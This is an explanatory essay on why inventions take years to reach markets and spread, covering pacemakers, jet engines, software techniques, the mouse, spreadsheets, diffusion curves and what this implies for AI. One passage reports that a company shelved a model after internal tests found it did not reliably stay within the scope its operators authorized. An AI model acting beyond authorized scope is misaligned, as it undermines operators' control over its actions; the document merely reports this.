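The totals range from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. Lithium-ion batteries, which depended on new materials, took 12 years to reach the market, within the range that the Materials Genome Initiative gave. The median total was 27 years for products that replaced something similar and 35.5 years for entirely new kinds of product.

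Gross and colleagues suggest that power generation is slow because power stations last for decades, so owners seldom replace them, and because engineers need time to work up to large units. Power technologies took 12 years longer than the others to reach the market but only four years longer to spread from there. This fits the scale-up explanation better, since long-lived power stations would mainly slow a technology's spread after its introduction. However, four technologies are a small sample. A firm learns from each large plant only after building and running it, much as self-driving cars improved only as fast as they could safely drive.

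Regulation accounts for a measurable delay in one case, combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Gross and colleagues found that these plants took 46 years to become widespread in Britain, from 1949 to 1995. That figure includes the 15 years from 1975 to 1990, about a third of the total, when a European rule restricted the use of gas for electricity. After the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the plants became widespread in five years.

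Solar power's 55-year lag in Germany was due mostly to cost and had little to do with permits. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and used a panel to power telephone lines in Georgia the next year. The first commercial supply to the German grid came in 1991. Solar cells were useful almost at once in places without power lines, but they were much too expensive to compete with a coal plant. By the rule Enos used, the lag might have been only a few years.

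Some disagreements about whether energy technologies are always slow also come from measuring the time differently. Benjamin Sovacool lists nuclear power in France among the quick transitions. Gross and colleagues put it at 39 years, but they counted from 1941, 18 years before the first commercial supply.

The typical lag in the sample is probably too short, for two reasons. The sample leaves out technologies that failed, which never became widespread. And for products that are still spreading, the latest figure had to serve as the peak, so the 20 percent mark comes too early. The sample gives LED lights a lag of 24 years, although they made up only 0.6 percent of British household bulbs in 2016.

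### What plays this role for AI

Physical products developed with AI still face the full delays of testing and approval. According to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*, Insilico Medicine used AI to cut the discovery of a drug for fibrosis (tissue scarring) from six years to 18 months. Based on the durations in the drug table, this would shorten the total from about 16.5 years to 12. Even if discovery took no time, the remaining stages would take about 10.5 years.

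Better drugs could also help by failing less often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that nearly 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs get through phase I, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs historically. But in phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeed, the same as other drugs. Most AI projects have also focused on well-understood biology, where safety problems are already less likely.

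Programs that diagnose disease count as medical devices in the United States. Most AI products of this kind have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, often without a new trial on patients. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so the process takes months, while a drug takes most of a decade. Since 2022, US law has also let makers get planned updates cleared in advance, so they don't need a new application for each one.

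Light testing before a product is sold can slow its adoption. Doctors who remember how Epic's sepsis tool failed in hospitals have good reason to wait for more evidence than the law requires.

The EU's AI Act covers more of the economy, with rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. For most of these uses the provider certifies its own compliance, so it doesn't have to wait for outside approval. It does need time to prepare, but a large company can do this while it is still building the product.

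The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Most systems on sale before the deadline are exempt until their makers change them significantly, which gives companies a reason to release sooner. Over the next few years, the Act may therefore speed high-risk products to market as much as it delays them.

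The most direct parallel to a failed trial came from a company's own tests. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorized in internal tests. No regulator required the tests or set a pass mark, so OpenAI could decide how long the delay would last.

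There are too few cases to give a typical length for such delays in releasing AI models, but there are reasons to think they will be much shorter than drug trials. A drug trial has to wait for tumors to grow or infections to occur, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and find a common fault within days. Customers keep the earlier models in the meantime, so withholding a new model delays an improvement but doesn't slow the spread of those already on sale.

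The main reason for doubt is that some faults take time to appear, as they do in hot metal. If companies want an AI agent to work unsupervised for a month, an hour-long test reveals little about how it will behave in the fourth week, and running more copies of it doesn't help. Fixing a fault may also take longer than finding it, particularly if nobody understands why the model went wrong. If either problem grows as models take on longer tasks, AI could end up with a testing stage that earlier software hardly had.

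## Inventions that waited for a missing component

Testing delays inventions that already work, but others cannot work, or cannot work well enough to sell, until someone can supply an *enabling component*, meaning a part, material or supporting technology that the invention cannot do without. Battelle's researchers used missing components to explain the widest contrast among their nine innovations, between the heart pacemaker's lag of 32 years and the video tape recorder's lag of six.

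According to Klein's summary, the pacemaker faced social taboos, opposition from doctors and others, and a world war that diverted medical resources between 1928 and 1960, but the most serious obstacle was probably the lack of suitable electronics and materials. The video recorder needed only existing technology, so its developers went from conception in 1950 to a finished machine in 1956.

### The parts inside a pacemaker

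In heart block, the heart's electrical signal fails to reach its main pumping chambers, and a pacemaker supplies a regular pulse instead. According to *What Is Medical Technology and Why Should It Be Assessed?*, a 1976 chapter from the Office of Technology Assessment, people knew by 1791 that electricity could stimulate a frog's heart. In 1932 the cardiologist Albert Hyman showed that pulses from a needle pushed through the chest wall could stimulate a human heart. Some people objected that he was tampering with Divine Providence, and no American manufacturer would make his device.

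Invention & Technology's *Many Paths To The Pacemaker* describes the pacemakers that followed. In 1952 Paul Zoll, a Boston cardiologist, built one the size of a tabletop radio. It plugged into the wall and worked through electrodes strapped to the chest. It needed 50 volts or more, which many adults could bear only briefly. In 1957 the surgeon Walton Lillehei began sewing a wire into the heart wall of children recovering from surgery, which cut the voltage to less than five. His patients still depended on a wall socket, and when one needed an X-ray on another floor, the staff had to run wires down the stairwell.

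The surgeon William Chardack and the engineer Wilson Greatbatch implanted a successful, fully internal pacemaker in a patient in June 1960. It ran on ten small mercury-zinc cells, a type that dates from 1947 and first powered Army walkie-talkies. Two junction transistors, which manufacturers began to sell in the early 1950s, kept the circuit small. Epoxy resin and a silicone rubber shell kept out body fluids. The pacemaker therefore had to wait for silicones, which did not succeed commercially until 1943, after a lag of 39 years, the longest on Klein's chemical list.

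These dates make it possible to split the lag. Let *I* be the year someone conceives the product, *C* the year its last missing component arrives, and *D* the number of years of development after that. Then

lag = max(0, *C* − *I*) + *D*.

The pacemaker was invented in 1928, but the last component it needed became available only in about 1952, so it waited about 24 years and then took about eight more to develop. The video recorder had no such wait, because all its components were available before 1950, and it took six years to develop. Once the parts existed, the pacemaker took only about two years longer to develop than the video recorder.

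The split is rough, because 1952 is an approximate date and the pacemaker still lacked a good wire. Lillehei's wires sometimes broke; a heart beating once a second bends a wire 86,400 times a day. Scar tissue also formed around the tip, so doctors had to keep raising the voltage. Chardack and Greatbatch spent about a year extending the life of their device in dogs from four hours to four months, and finally adopted a new connector from the manufacturer Medtronic.

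Even if all the pacemaker's parts had been available in 1940, doctors' beliefs would probably still have delayed it. Surgeons in the 1940s would have found it inconceivable to run a wire into the heart wall. Most heart specialists also thought heart block was rare, because patients tended to die before anyone referred them to a specialist.

The video recorder was also hard to build. *Magnetic Recording and the Broadcasting Industry* (1967) describes the technical problems as formidable and reports that no other firm had solved them when Ampex produced its machine. Opponents inside Ampex almost stopped the project. But Ampex's own engineers could work on the technical problems, whereas Hyman could do nothing in 1932 to bring about the transistor. Medical devices are especially prone to waits like Hyman's. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) observes that they generally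 depend on advances from outside medicine, in fields such as microelectronics, materials and optics.

### A scanner, a shunt and a jet engine

The computerized tomography (CT) scanner was impractical before computers. It sends X-rays through the body from many directions and calculates an image of a slice from the results. Mathematicians had worked out a basis for these calculations early in the twentieth century, but the calculations were too laborious to do by hand. William Oldendorf and Allan Cormack built crude scanners in the early 1960s, when computers were available, but a clinical scanner did not appear until 1971.

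Lack of funding caused most of the delay in that last decade. American government agencies did not see the scanner's potential, and companies expected the remaining engineering to cost more than they could earn. Godfrey Hounsfield of the British electronics firm EMI began work on the same concept in 1967, and EMI also hesitated until the British government paid for four prototypes. A workable scanner was ready in 1971. Counted from the mathematics, the lag was more than half a century, and for most of that time there was no computer to use. Counted from the first crude devices, it was about ten years, and the lack of a computer explains none of it.

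The part missing from the artificial kidney was much simpler. Willem Kolff built the first dialysis machine in the Netherlands in the early 1940s from a bathtub, car parts and sausage casings. It could clean a patient's blood, but each session required surgery to insert tubes into an artery and a vein. Doctors could therefore use it only to keep people alive through temporary kidney failure, and by 1960 the longest anyone had survived on a machine was 181 days. That year Belding Scribner's group in Seattle developed a semipermanent tube that joined an artery to a vein and let staff connect the machine without a new operation each time. His first three patients were all still alive in 1970.

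Kolff's dialysis machine worked for short-term kidney failure but was unusable for permanent failure without a small device, the shunt. Even with the shunt, not everyone who needed dialysis got it, because machines and money were still scarce. US federal insurance began covering nearly all patients only in the 1970s.

Frank Whittle applied for a British patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in August 1939. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, concludes in a 2026 study excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily that the engine had to wait for better compressors and for steels that could withstand high temperatures, but needed no new physical theory.

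A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and passes the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. Only the energy left over can push the aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both machines have efficiency *e*, the work left over is

100*e* − 50/*e*.

Suppose a gas turbine engine has a turbine that would ideally produce 100 units of work and a compressor that would ideally need 50. If both are 70 percent efficient, the turbine produces 70 units and the compressor needs 71.4, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. At 80 percent efficiency, the turbine produces 80 units and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 units. Better steel also helps by allowing hotter gas. If that raised the turbine's ideal output from 100 units to 120, an engine with 70 percent efficiency would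 have 12.6 units to spare.

Steady improvement in a component can turn a useless design into a useful one within a few years, so a string of failures is weak evidence against an idea. The videophones that failed after 1964 had the same features people later wanted, but *Timing Technology* argues that they weren't good enough.

### When the parts came first

The maser amplifies microwaves by making energized molecules release their energy together, and it led to the laser. Unlike the pacemaker, it was conceived after its components were available. Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the maser's scientific and technical ingredients were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Einstein had described the underlying effect, stimulated emission, in 1917. Townes had his idea in 1951, and his group had a working maser by 1954.

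The delay was probably due in part to specialization. Physicists who studied molecules knew about stimulated emission, and radio engineers knew how to handle microwaves, but few people knew both subjects well before wartime radar work brought the two fields together.

The maser's components were available before anyone had the idea for it, so in the formula the wait for components is zero and the lag is only about three years. Enos's kind of lag excludes the decades before 1951, which are a separate interval between when somebody could have made a maser and when somebody thought of it.

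People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough for it. Once they were, it took only a short time for somebody to use them. By Palmer Luckey's account, somebody only had to notice that a headset was possible, and by mid-2008 one would have cost about $500 to build.

### Potter's 166 inventions

Potter wanted to know how common waits like the maser's are, so he took a list of major inventions that runs to 1970 and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when people could first have made each one. For 166 of them, Claude estimated both the earliest date at which the invention was plausible and a date at which making it would have been straightforward.

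| Measure | Number of inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared within 50 years of becoming plausible | 107 of 166 | 64% |
| Appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward | 150 of 166 | 90% |
| Appeared more than 100 years after becoming plausible | 30 of 166 | 18% |
| Post-1900 inventions that appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward | 45 of 60 | 75% |

The waits shortened over time. All but one of the 30 inventions that waited more than a century appeared before 1900, and no later one waited more than 50 years after it became straightforward. Medical inventions waited longest and electronic ones least. Missing technology held inventions back far more often than missing science, but radio had to wait for Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves, and the transistor for a quantum theory of solids.

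Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess, not a thorough expert analysis. He would not swear to their accuracy but thinks they are mostly good. His discussion of the longest waits shows how much their length depends on what counts as the invention. Claude judged that people could have made John Loud's ballpoint pen of 1888 much earlier, but Loud's pen worked badly. László Bíró produced the useful version in 1938, and Claude estimated that it became possible much later than Loud's. Enos's six-year lag for the ballpoint pen fits a count that starts with Bíró, and starting with Loud would add 50 years.

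Some of the longest waits were for something that would make the invention useful. A hypodermic needle was of little value until doctors had something to inject, such as morphine, which dates from the early 1800s. Elisha Otis's safety brake for elevators would have had few buyers before steam engines made elevators common. Potter could see no obstacle to a few inventions, including the safety pin, except that nobody had thought of them.

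Two features of the method probably make recent waits look too short. Claude had information about how each invention came about, and hindsight tends to make the parts an inventor used look like the parts the invention required. Any gap between those parts and the inventor's idea then looks small. The list also ends in 1970, so an invention that needed a transistor, first demonstrated in 1947, could have waited at most 23 years, which may account for some of the short waits in electronics.

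The study also measures only the time until invention. A product can appear within a year of becoming possible and then take 20 years to reach a buyer, so Potter's figures neither support nor contradict Enos's. They suggest that inventors in the twentieth century usually noticed new parts fairly quickly, which makes it more important to forecast when parts will arrive than how soon inventors will notice them.

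### Dating what is missing

A forecaster can apply this to any new technology by listing what it still lacks and estimating when each item is likely to arrive. The 1976 chapter on medical technology contains two such attempts, with very different results. One concerned pacemakers, whose batteries ran down quickly. The chapter suggested that lithium cells might extend battery life to about ten years, and lithium batteries did become standard in pacemakers soon afterward.

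The other attempt was to give blind people some vision with brain implants. One volunteer had already identified a white stripe on a black background using a television camera wired to electrodes in his brain. The chapter detailed the remaining problems: electrodes might damage the brain, the body might degrade the electrodes, and existing electrodes could not stimulate a small enough area. It predicted useful devices "within the next few decades", but such implants were still experimental in the mid-2020s.

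The list for the implants was sensible, but nobody knew how to make the electrodes, whereas lithium cells already existed and needed adapting. A forecaster can predict with some confidence when a component will be ready if somebody already makes a weaker version and is improving it at a steady rate. Even then, the market may not respond on schedule. *Timing Technology* quotes a 2013 interview in which an observer of the phone industry recalled expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being disappointed repeatedly before they did.

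A short wait is much less likely when several components are missing, because the product needs all of them. If four components each have a 70 percent chance of arriving within ten years, independently of one another, the chance of having all four by then is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. If all four depended on the same advance, the chance would be close to 70 percent. Both figures are too high if the list of missing components is incomplete. A list for the pacemaker in 1950, for example, might have left out the wire.

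### What AI may lack

Language models are already on sale, but they lack some of what larger uses require. Of these missing components, computing capacity has the most predictable arrival date because data centers and power plants have construction schedules, though Anthropic acknowledges that chips and electricity may run short.

Narayanan thinks AI still needs practical experience, but it is harder to predict when AI will have enough, because jobs differ in how many rounds of learning they require and how long each round takes. People who expect faster progress doubt that AI will need many rounds outside the laboratory.

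Brooks thinks the missing component is businesses willing to reorganize around the software, though Mounk suggested that new companies could skip that step. No supplier can deliver such businesses, so they are more like the market that Otis's brake needed than like a battery.

AI may also lack an idea, although Anthropic expects scaling and repairs to keep research moving between rare great ideas. If so, AI could be in the position the maser was in, with the ingredients available but no way to predict when someone will combine them. Potter's figures are only limited reassurance, because his list includes only ideas that somebody eventually had.

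A list of what AI lacks can also be wrong. According to Gwern, researchers polled in 1969 made that mistake by playing down hardware. Companies now spending heavily on computing power could be overrating it.

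## Lags in software and computing

Over more than half a century of computing, software has often been slow to reach its users, even though a program needs no heat-resistant steel and usually no permit. In the best-known study, new ideas about software took an average of 17 years to become ready for general use. This suggests that materials and permits are not the only causes of long lags.

### Redwine and Riddle's 14 cases

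Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published that study, *Software Technology Maturation*, in 1985, when the US Defense Department worried that better programming techniques were arriving too slowly for its weapons. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, reports that they worked from case histories by specialists in each field. Locklear puts the number of technologies studied at 17 in one place and 14 in another, but the dated results cover 14.

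Some were broad areas, such as knowledge-based systems (an early branch of AI), compiler construction (writing programs that translate code into machine instructions) and formal verification (proving that a program does what it should). Structured programming and abstract data types were ideas about how to organize code. Others were methods or rules, including an Air Force regulation on buying software. The rest, such as the operating system Unix and the programming system Smalltalk-80, combined many earlier techniques.

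Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What marks the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | People explore ideas | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate and researchers solve parts of the problem | A clear solution in a paper or demonstration |
| 3. Development and extension | People try it out and generalize it | A usable version |
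| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers use it on real problems and write training materials | Use outside the group that developed it |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A wider group does the same | Substantial evidence that it is valuable |
| 6. Popularization | Supported commercial versions spread | Use by 40 percent, then 70 percent, of the community |

*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) reports that software technologies took 11 to 23 years, and 17 on average, to go from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin. They took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available after they were developed. If both averages end at about the same point, more than half of the 17 years passed before there was a finished technology to adopt.

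Because of the truncation problem, the 17-year average is probably too short for the whole group. It can presumably include only the technologies that had reached the last stage, popularization, by 1985. Only six of the 14 had done so: compiler construction, the Air Force regulation, structured programming, Unix, Smalltalk-80 and software engineering in general. Five others were in stage five, knowledge-based systems were in stage four, and two were still in stage three.

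Redwine and Riddle identified several obstacles to adopting new software techniques, none of which involved making copies. The techniques spread slowly inside large organizations and took time to learn. Contracts often gave suppliers no reason to use them, and experienced programmers felt threatened by changes to work they already did well. The ease of changing software could also cause delay, because people altered new techniques before introducing them.

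Some of the technologies were also delayed by a lack of components, as the pacemaker was. A standard for writing software could not mature before the techniques it governed. Structured programming matured quickly as an idea, but most programmers needed someone to turn such ideas into a specific technique, sometimes with supporting tools.

Most of these technologies, though, were ways of working rather than programs that somebody could buy and run. The 17 years are therefore good evidence about how fast a profession changes its methods, which is the kind of change Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI, but weaker evidence about how long a new program takes to go on sale. Redwine and Riddle also warned against using their figures for forecasts, because they thought they had too few cases to establish a typical time and that predicting one technology's timeline from others would be difficult,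 if not impossible.

### Later checks

Locklear examined 76 papers that cited the study and found that 63 agreed with it, 12 disagreed and one did neither. These counts measure the study's reputation, since a paper can cite the 17-year figure approvingly without timing any technology's development. Only ten of the papers applied the six stages to another technology. One found that designs for robot software had taken about 20 years to mature. Another found that the architecture of "systems of systems" was still maturing after about 14 years, which it described as slow.

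*The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006) is the most detailed of the ten. Software architecture is the study of how to organize the large parts of a program. Shaw and Clements dated the field's basic research from 1985, its concept formulation from 1992 and its popularization from 2000, and concluded that it had gone through the stages "pretty much right on schedule".

Software architecture took 15 years if the count starts with basic research. Pfleeger reports that Redwine and Riddle counted from concept formulation, which would give software architecture only eight years, less than their quickest case. Locklear, however, describes the study's 23-year maximum as running from basic research, so its readers disagree about the starting point. Shaw and Clements also left out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s, which would add another decade or more.

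Another frequently repeated figure comes from *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (Fowler and Levine, 1993), which called the passage of software technology into practice "normally a 20-year process". The figure is not independent of Redwine's, because one of the two references for it was Redwine's earlier work. It covers only radical innovations, not improvements to existing software. The paper's explanation of the delay is more useful than its number. A research prototype often has to work with other programs, and the standards for connecting them may be missing or incompatible, so somebody has to write or revise those standards first.

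Pfleeger accepted that the times were long but criticized how Redwine and Riddle chose their cases. They counted processes, standards and products all as "technology", which grouped together cases that are hard to compare, such as an Air Force regulation and an operating system. She also thought the 40 and 70 percent milestones should apply only to the developers a technology suits, not to the whole community. A technique for reusing code, for example, suits companies that build many similar programs. If those companies were a small part of the industry, the technique could reach all of them and still miss the 40 percent mark.

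### The 30-year rule

Bill Buxton, a designer and researcher who worked at Microsoft, gave a longer figure in *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008). He argued that new computing products usually follow decades of little-noticed work. He relied on a 2003 report by a board of the US National Research Council, which traced technologies such as time-sharing, local networks and relational databases from their origins to the point where each supported a billion-dollar industry. Buxton wrote that 20 years was typical and 30 was "not at all unusual".

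Buxton's main example was the computer mouse. Douglas Engelbart and William English built the first one in the mid-1960s. Buxton dates it to about 1965 in this essay and to 1964 in *Forward into the Past* (2004), while the journalist Timothy B. Lee dates it to 1963. Engelbart demonstrated it in 1968, and the Xerox research center in Palo Alto used a version on its Alto computer from about 1973. Buxton believes the first computer sold with a mouse was the PERQ workstation, in 1980. Apple's Macintosh made the mouse famous in 1984, and he thinks it became ubiquitous only with Windows 95.

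Lee turned this into a general rule in a 2013 article for *The Washington Post*, which Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial Success* quotes at length. A computing idea spends a decade or more maturing among researchers, and turning it into a viable product can take another. His examples were the mouse, which came into wide use only in the early 1990s, and packet switching, which sends data in small blocks that can share a line. The ARPANET, the first packet-switched network, started in 1969, but Americans widely adopted internet access only around 2000.

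Hardware caused most of the mouse's delay. Mother Jones points out that a mouse is of little use without windows and icons on the screen, and the cheap processors of around 1980 could not draw them fast enough. The chip in the first Macintosh could barely do so, in black and white on a small screen. Users' habits and existing programs added to the delay. *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes Lee, who notes that text-based DOS dominated until Microsoft produced tolerable versions of Windows in the early 1990s.

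Packet networks were slow to reach wide commercial use because they needed standards, rule changes and equipment. The ARPANET switched to the internet's present basic protocols only in 1983, and the US government kept commercial traffic off its main research network into the early 1990s. Households also needed a computer, a modem and a reason to go online.

The billion-dollar test leaves out failures and anything that stayed small. The Research Council's reports also support different figures, depending on where the count starts and ends. Buxton described the time from laboratory to billion-dollar industry as about 20 years "in almost every case". According to the Computing Research Association (2015), the same series of charts shows that the earliest research came more than 15 years before the first product in a number of cases. Slides for the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation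 in Information Technology* (2015) give 10 to 15 years from a research breakthrough to economic impact. The three figures may be compatible, since a breakthrough usually comes some years after the earliest research, but a forecaster who uses one of them has to count from the same starting point.

Buxton's example of the liquid-crystal display shows how much a measured lag can depend on its starting point. He counts 116 years from the discovery of liquid crystals in 1888 to the mass market. But he also dates the first prototype display to 1968 and the first watches with one to 1970, which makes the lag from prototype to first product two years.

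Lee used his rule to predict that commercial self-driving cars would arrive in the 2020s and become common in the 2030s, counting from 2005, when he thought a car first drove itself over a long distance. The first part was right, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. However, cars may not be a good test of a rule about computing.

Buxton drew the stronger conclusion that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old. Language models are a counterexample if the technology is considered to be the transformer, which went from a research paper to ChatGPT in about five years, but not if it is considered to be the neural network.

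### Six timelines

The table covers the mouse, packet networks, and four programs or methods. It dates first commercial use from the first product that people commonly remember. The dates of wide use are rough, and the measure differs between technologies. The date for spreadsheets, for example, is the year for which a study found that 10 percent of Americans who used computers at work used spreadsheets.

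| Technology | Invention | First commercial use | Wide use | Lag (years) | Diffusion lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1964 | 1980 | 1995 | 16 | 15 |
| Packet networks | 1969 | 1975 | about 2000 | 6 | 25 |
| Relational database | 1970 | 1979 | about 1990 | 9 | 11 |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | 1989 | about 2000 | 13 | 11 |
| Spreadsheet | 1978 | 1979 | 1989 | 1 | 10 |
| World Wide Web | 1989 | 1994 | about 2000 | 5 | 6 |

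Lee's rule fits the mouse and packet networks, which each took 31 years in total, but those are the examples he chose. The median total for all six is 22 years, close to the Research Council's figure.

The median lag to first commercial use for the six technologies in the table is 7.5 years, slightly less than the eight years for Enos's 35 products. Some little-known products predate those in the table. Honeywell offered a relational database for one of its computers in 1976, and makers of specialized security equipment were selling public-key devices by the mid-1980s. Using those dates lowers the median to about six years. Six famous technologies are a poor sample, but nothing about them suggests that computing avoided the lag to first commercial use.

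**The relational database** was slow to reach commercial use mainly because the idea was unfinished. Edgar Codd of IBM proposed in 1970 that databases store data in simple tables. Users would describe the records they wanted, and the program would work out how to find them, whereas existing databases required a programmer to spell out the route from one record to the next. Codd's scheme was clear, but nobody knew whether a program could choose routes well enough to compete with a skilled programmer. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of the 1970s showing that it could.

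IBM also had little reason to hurry, since it already sold a successful database of the older kind. The small company that became Oracle built a product from IBM's published research and began selling it in 1979, two years before IBM released its own. A common query language, which became an American standard in 1986, then made it easier for customers to commit to the new type.

**Public-key cryptography** lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three MIT researchers found a practical method, RSA, the following year. The arithmetic was slow on the computers of the day, but the bigger obstacle was that few people wanted to send secrets to strangers by computer. Lotus Notes, an office program released in 1989, brought the method to many companies. Demand became widespread only when people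 began typing credit card numbers into websites.

Regulation can delay even software that poses no physical risk. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it, so software companies sold weakened versions abroad.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already worked out the ideas behind the method between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept them secret until 1997, so outsiders could not have measured the lag from this earlier invention at the time.

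**The spreadsheet** took either 18 years or about one to reach the market, depending on whom one credits with inventing it. The accounting professor Richard Mattessich described a computerized spreadsheet for budgeting in 1961. Dan Bricklin, a business student, had the idea for VisiCalc in 1978, and it went on sale for the Apple II personal computer in October 1979. Hardware explains the longer lag. In 1961 a computer filled a room, and an accountant could not change a number and watch the totals move. By 1978 the Apple II was on sale, and some businesses soon bought one just to run VisiCalc. Spreadsheets took longer to spread, and the 10 percent figure for 1989, which Locklear takes from a case study by Christopher Scaffidi, is from a decade after the first sale.

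**The World Wide Web**, along with the spreadsheet, had the shortest total lag. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and had a working browser and server by the end of 1990. The internet and its standards already existed, and Berners-Lee added simple standards for addressing and formatting pages. In 1993 CERN made the software free for anyone to use. The browser Mosaic, released that year, ran on ordinary personal computers. Netscape released its commercial browser in December 1994, and by 2000 about half of American adults were online.

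The idea of linked documents predated the Web, however. Ted Nelson published the word "hypertext" in 1965, and Engelbart's 1968 demonstration included clickable links. Measuring the Web's lag from Nelson's work and the spreadsheet's from Mattessich's would raise the median lag for the six technologies from 7.5 years to 14.5.

### How fast computer scientists use each other's work

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) found that computing ideas spread unusually slowly among researchers, so the delays may not all come later, in engineering or adoption. The study covered about 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities and 240,000 from the 200 American companies that spent most on research, all published between 1981 and 1999. For each field, it estimated the age at which a paper is most likely to be cited by another university.

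Citations in computer science took the longest to peak, at 4.25 years, compared with 2.85 for chemistry and 1.75 for physics, the fastest field. The average for all fields was about 3.5 years. Companies took as long to cite university papers as universities did.

The result depends on the shape of the curve they fitted. They assumed that the chance of citing a paper *L* years old is proportional to

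e^(−*βL*) × (1 − e^(−*γL*)).

The right-hand factor rises as news of the paper spreads, and the left-hand (obsolescence) factor falls as the paper goes out of date. When *γ* is small compared with *β*, the curve peaks at about 1/*β* years, and the average lag is about twice that. These approximations make *β* about 0.24 for computer science and 0.57 for physics, so the obsolescence factor falls by about 21 percent a year in computer science and about 44 percent a year in physics.

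Adams and colleagues could only estimate one *γ*, which governs how quickly news spreads, for all fields together. The differences they found between fields therefore come entirely from *β*, which governs how quickly papers become obsolete. Computer science may look slow because its papers stayed useful for longer rather than because researchers took longer to notice them. The study's data also came from journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences.

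Even if the slowness is real, a gap of a year or two in citations is small compared with a lag of 17 years. Citations also show when researchers used an idea, whether or not a company ever sold anything based on it. These figures predate the practice, now routine in AI, of posting papers online before publication. The figures give reason to doubt that computing ideas always traveled faster than others, but they are little help in dating AI's products.

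### Which lags were short

The spreadsheet and the Web had the shortest lags, both from conception in their commercial form to market and in total. The equipment they needed was already on sale. An accountant could buy VisiCalc without asking colleagues to change anything, and a reader could try the Web in an afternoon. Both also did something people plainly wanted. Redwine and Riddle called this "latent demand" and thought that where it was strong, adoption could be almost instantaneous. They found that simple technologies and small extensions of familiar ones also spread faster.

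The slow cases lacked at least one of these advantages. The mouse needed better machines and new programs, and public-key cryptography needed people who had secrets to send. The methods that Redwine and Riddle studied required managers to commit to them and whole teams to retrain. A working program can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to its quality. An antitrust settlement kept Unix's owner, AT&T, out of the computer business until 1984, which helps explain the 15-year wait that Brooks describes.

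The short cases look fast partly because of when the count starts. Bricklin had his idea after the Apple II was on sale, and Burton built on the work of earlier chemists. These cases are therefore suitable for forecasting a product whose parts already exist, but not AI that still needs a missing idea or component.

A chatbot resembles the spreadsheet and the Web because one person can try it on a machine they already own. ChatGPT spread quickly. An AI system that takes over a company's procedures is closer to the methods that took 17 years, unless it can do the retraining and reorganizing itself.

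Quick uptake can also be a poor sign of lasting use. Pfleeger wrote that many companies in the 1990s adopted promising software techniques before anyone had good evidence that they worked. Teams used Java while its standard was still changing, and it lasted. But other companies bought tools to automate software design, which vendors later withdrew, or trained staff in methods that hardly anyone went on to use.

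## From first sale to widespread use, including AI's record so far

Redwine and Riddle's last two milestones are use by 40 percent and then 70 percent of a community. Both are points on a curve that economists have fitted to new technologies since the 1950s to describe the diffusion lag. Chatbots and AI coding tools have been on sale for several years, so their adoption can already be compared with that of older technologies.

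### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn. The share of land planted with it rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the usual formula for such a curve:

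share using = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *t* is time, *K* is the ceiling, *a* shifts the curve earlier or later, and *b* sets its speed. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. With *b* at 0.2, for example, that ratio grows by 22 percent a year. Going from 10 percent (one user for every nine non-users) to 90 percent (nine users for every non-user) means multiplying it by 81, which takes 22 years.

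Economists explain the shape in two main ways. In one, adoption spreads like an infection because people learn about a technology from its users. Growth is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many non-users left to learn. In the other, everyone may know about the technology, but it is worth more to some firms and households than to others, and each buys once the price or quality is good enough for its needs. Andrew McAfee's claim that AI can spread quickly over the internet is persuasive if people are waiting to hear about AI or get access to it, but much less so if they are waiting for a product that suits them.

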